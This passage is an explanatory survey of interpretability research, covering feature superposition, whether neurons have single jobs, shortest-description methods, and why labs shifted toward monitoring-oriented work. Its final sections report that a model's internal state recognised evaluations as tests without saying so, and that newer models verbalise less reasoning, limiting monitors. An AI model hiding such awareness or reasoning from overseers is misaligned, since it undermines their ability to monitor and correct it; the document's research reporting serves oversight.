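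In principle, a network can store m rare features in a number of neurons proportional to log m. It can also compute with those features using few neurons. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 that one layer of about m^(2/3) neurons can work out, for every pair of m rare features, whether both are present. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 100 neurons for about 500,000 pairs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

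Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a limit in the other direction in the same year. For a broad class of calculations, a network needs at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters to compute m features. So a network can compute many more features than it has neurons, but not more than it has parameters. If we again ignore constants, a network with 8 billion parameters could compute at most about 300 million features. A list of those features would be tiny compared with the lookup table, but still too long for a person to read.

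Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a complete list of features wouldn't make the weights readable. Features are connected through lists of numbers much shorter than the list of features, so strong connections can arise between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections joined features that never occurred together in millions of tokens. Someone who read such a network like a program would find instructions that do nothing useful and would have to recognise them as accidental.

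### Do most neurons have one job?

Superposition became a popular explanation because neurons looked confusing. In a 2023 study of a small language model, Anthropic researchers rated how well they could explain its neurons, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a long dictionary of features and rewrite the original network's activity as a sum of a few of them.

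In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this change of direction had been a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are still unexplained.

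Cammarata thinks many neurons appear to mix unrelated features because of the way they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude it detected unrelated things. The field's most famous example of an apparent mixture was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both.

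Two studies from November 2026 support part of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), one of the two and also from Goodfire, examined the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity of its expert neurons to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated jobs.

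*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more probable. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

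*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests a different part of the argument. It measures how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

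That number matters more for understanding the network than the share does. If Cammarata is right, the neurons already correspond to the variables in Olah's comparison with a program, and researchers can skip the difficult step of untangling them. But labeling each neuron would not explain how a few hundred thousand of them combine to produce a single token, and a different set may be active for the next one.

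### Choosing the shortest explanation

If a network's activity can be divided up in many ways, one proposal for choosing the right division is to pick the one that gives the shortest total description, as in the two-part code for the weather record.

Sparse autoencoders show why a rule of this kind is needed. Their designers want each input to use as few dictionary entries as possible, but the surest way to do that is to give every input its own entry, which makes the dictionary a lookup table. Counting the bits in the dictionary rules this out. Suppose we describe 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels of 8 bits. If the dictionary contains every image, 16 bits are enough to identify each one, but the dictionary itself takes 376 million bits. A dictionary of 1,000 pen strokes takes only 6 million. If each digit combines ten strokes, identifying them and stating their strengths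 might take 180 bits, or 11 million for all the images, plus the bits needed to correct any errors.

Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this principle to handwritten digits in 2024. The best descriptions used features that looked like large line segments, while descriptions that used whole memorised digits or tiny fragments did worse. People would describe a digit in a similar way, but handwritten digits are much easier to describe than the activity of a language model.

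Dan Braun and colleagues applied the same idea to the weights themselves in 2025. Their method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which the components are as simple as possible and each input needs only a few of them. On small artificial networks with known mechanisms, it recovered the right components, including some that shared neurons or were spread over several layers. Eric Michaud and colleagues had gone further with very small networks in 2024, automatically translating them into short Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

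The shortest description of a network may not explain how it works. A short program can regenerate AlphaZero's weights by repeating its training, but the program contains nothing about how the network chooses a move. Compact proofs avoid this problem because their compactness is measured by the number of calculation steps, and repeating the training would take far too many.

A short description can also be false. The rules of Othello fit on a page and predict almost every move the Othello network treats as legal, yet the network seems to rely on a large collection of local rules. The shortest description of its behaviour would therefore give the wrong mechanism. Braun and colleagues guard against this by requiring their components to add up to the real weights. Gross and colleagues also found that their shortest proofs departed furthest from what the network does.

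Shorter descriptions also aren't necessarily easier to read. A zip file is shorter than the text it contains, but a person can't read it without unzipping it. Programmers deliberately make their code longer than necessary by using descriptive names, adding comments and splitting up steps that would fit on one line. The best explanation for a person probably contains a lot of repetition, and it isn't clear how to count bits in a way that favors useful repetition.

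### How far this reaches in large models

Nobody has a compact proof about a large language model. One obstacle is that errors compound over dozens of layers. Another is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the network is supposed to do. "Name the largest number" is exact, but no one has written an equally exact definition of a good reply to a question. Researchers could still try to prove narrower claims, as they did for the collision-avoidance networks, though those networks have only a few inputs and a language model has thousands of tokens.

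The groups with the most resources have moved away from full reverse engineering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from that goal to problems it could solve directly, measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because a complete account has proven difficult.

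Another, more urgent reason was that people can partly monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models need to write out less of it. Lindsey mentions that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Monitoring such models requires some way to read their internal activity, even if nobody can explain the mechanisms behind it.

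One approach is to translate a network's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to do this. The first receives the list of numbers representing the model's state at one point in a text and writes a description of it. The second reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain as much of the information as possible. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

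This training requires only that the second copy can use the descriptions, not that they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also describe the model's state on one input at a time, after someone has run the model on that input. That can reveal a problem as it happens, but it doesn't replace the understanding of untried inputs that Olah hoped to get from the weights.
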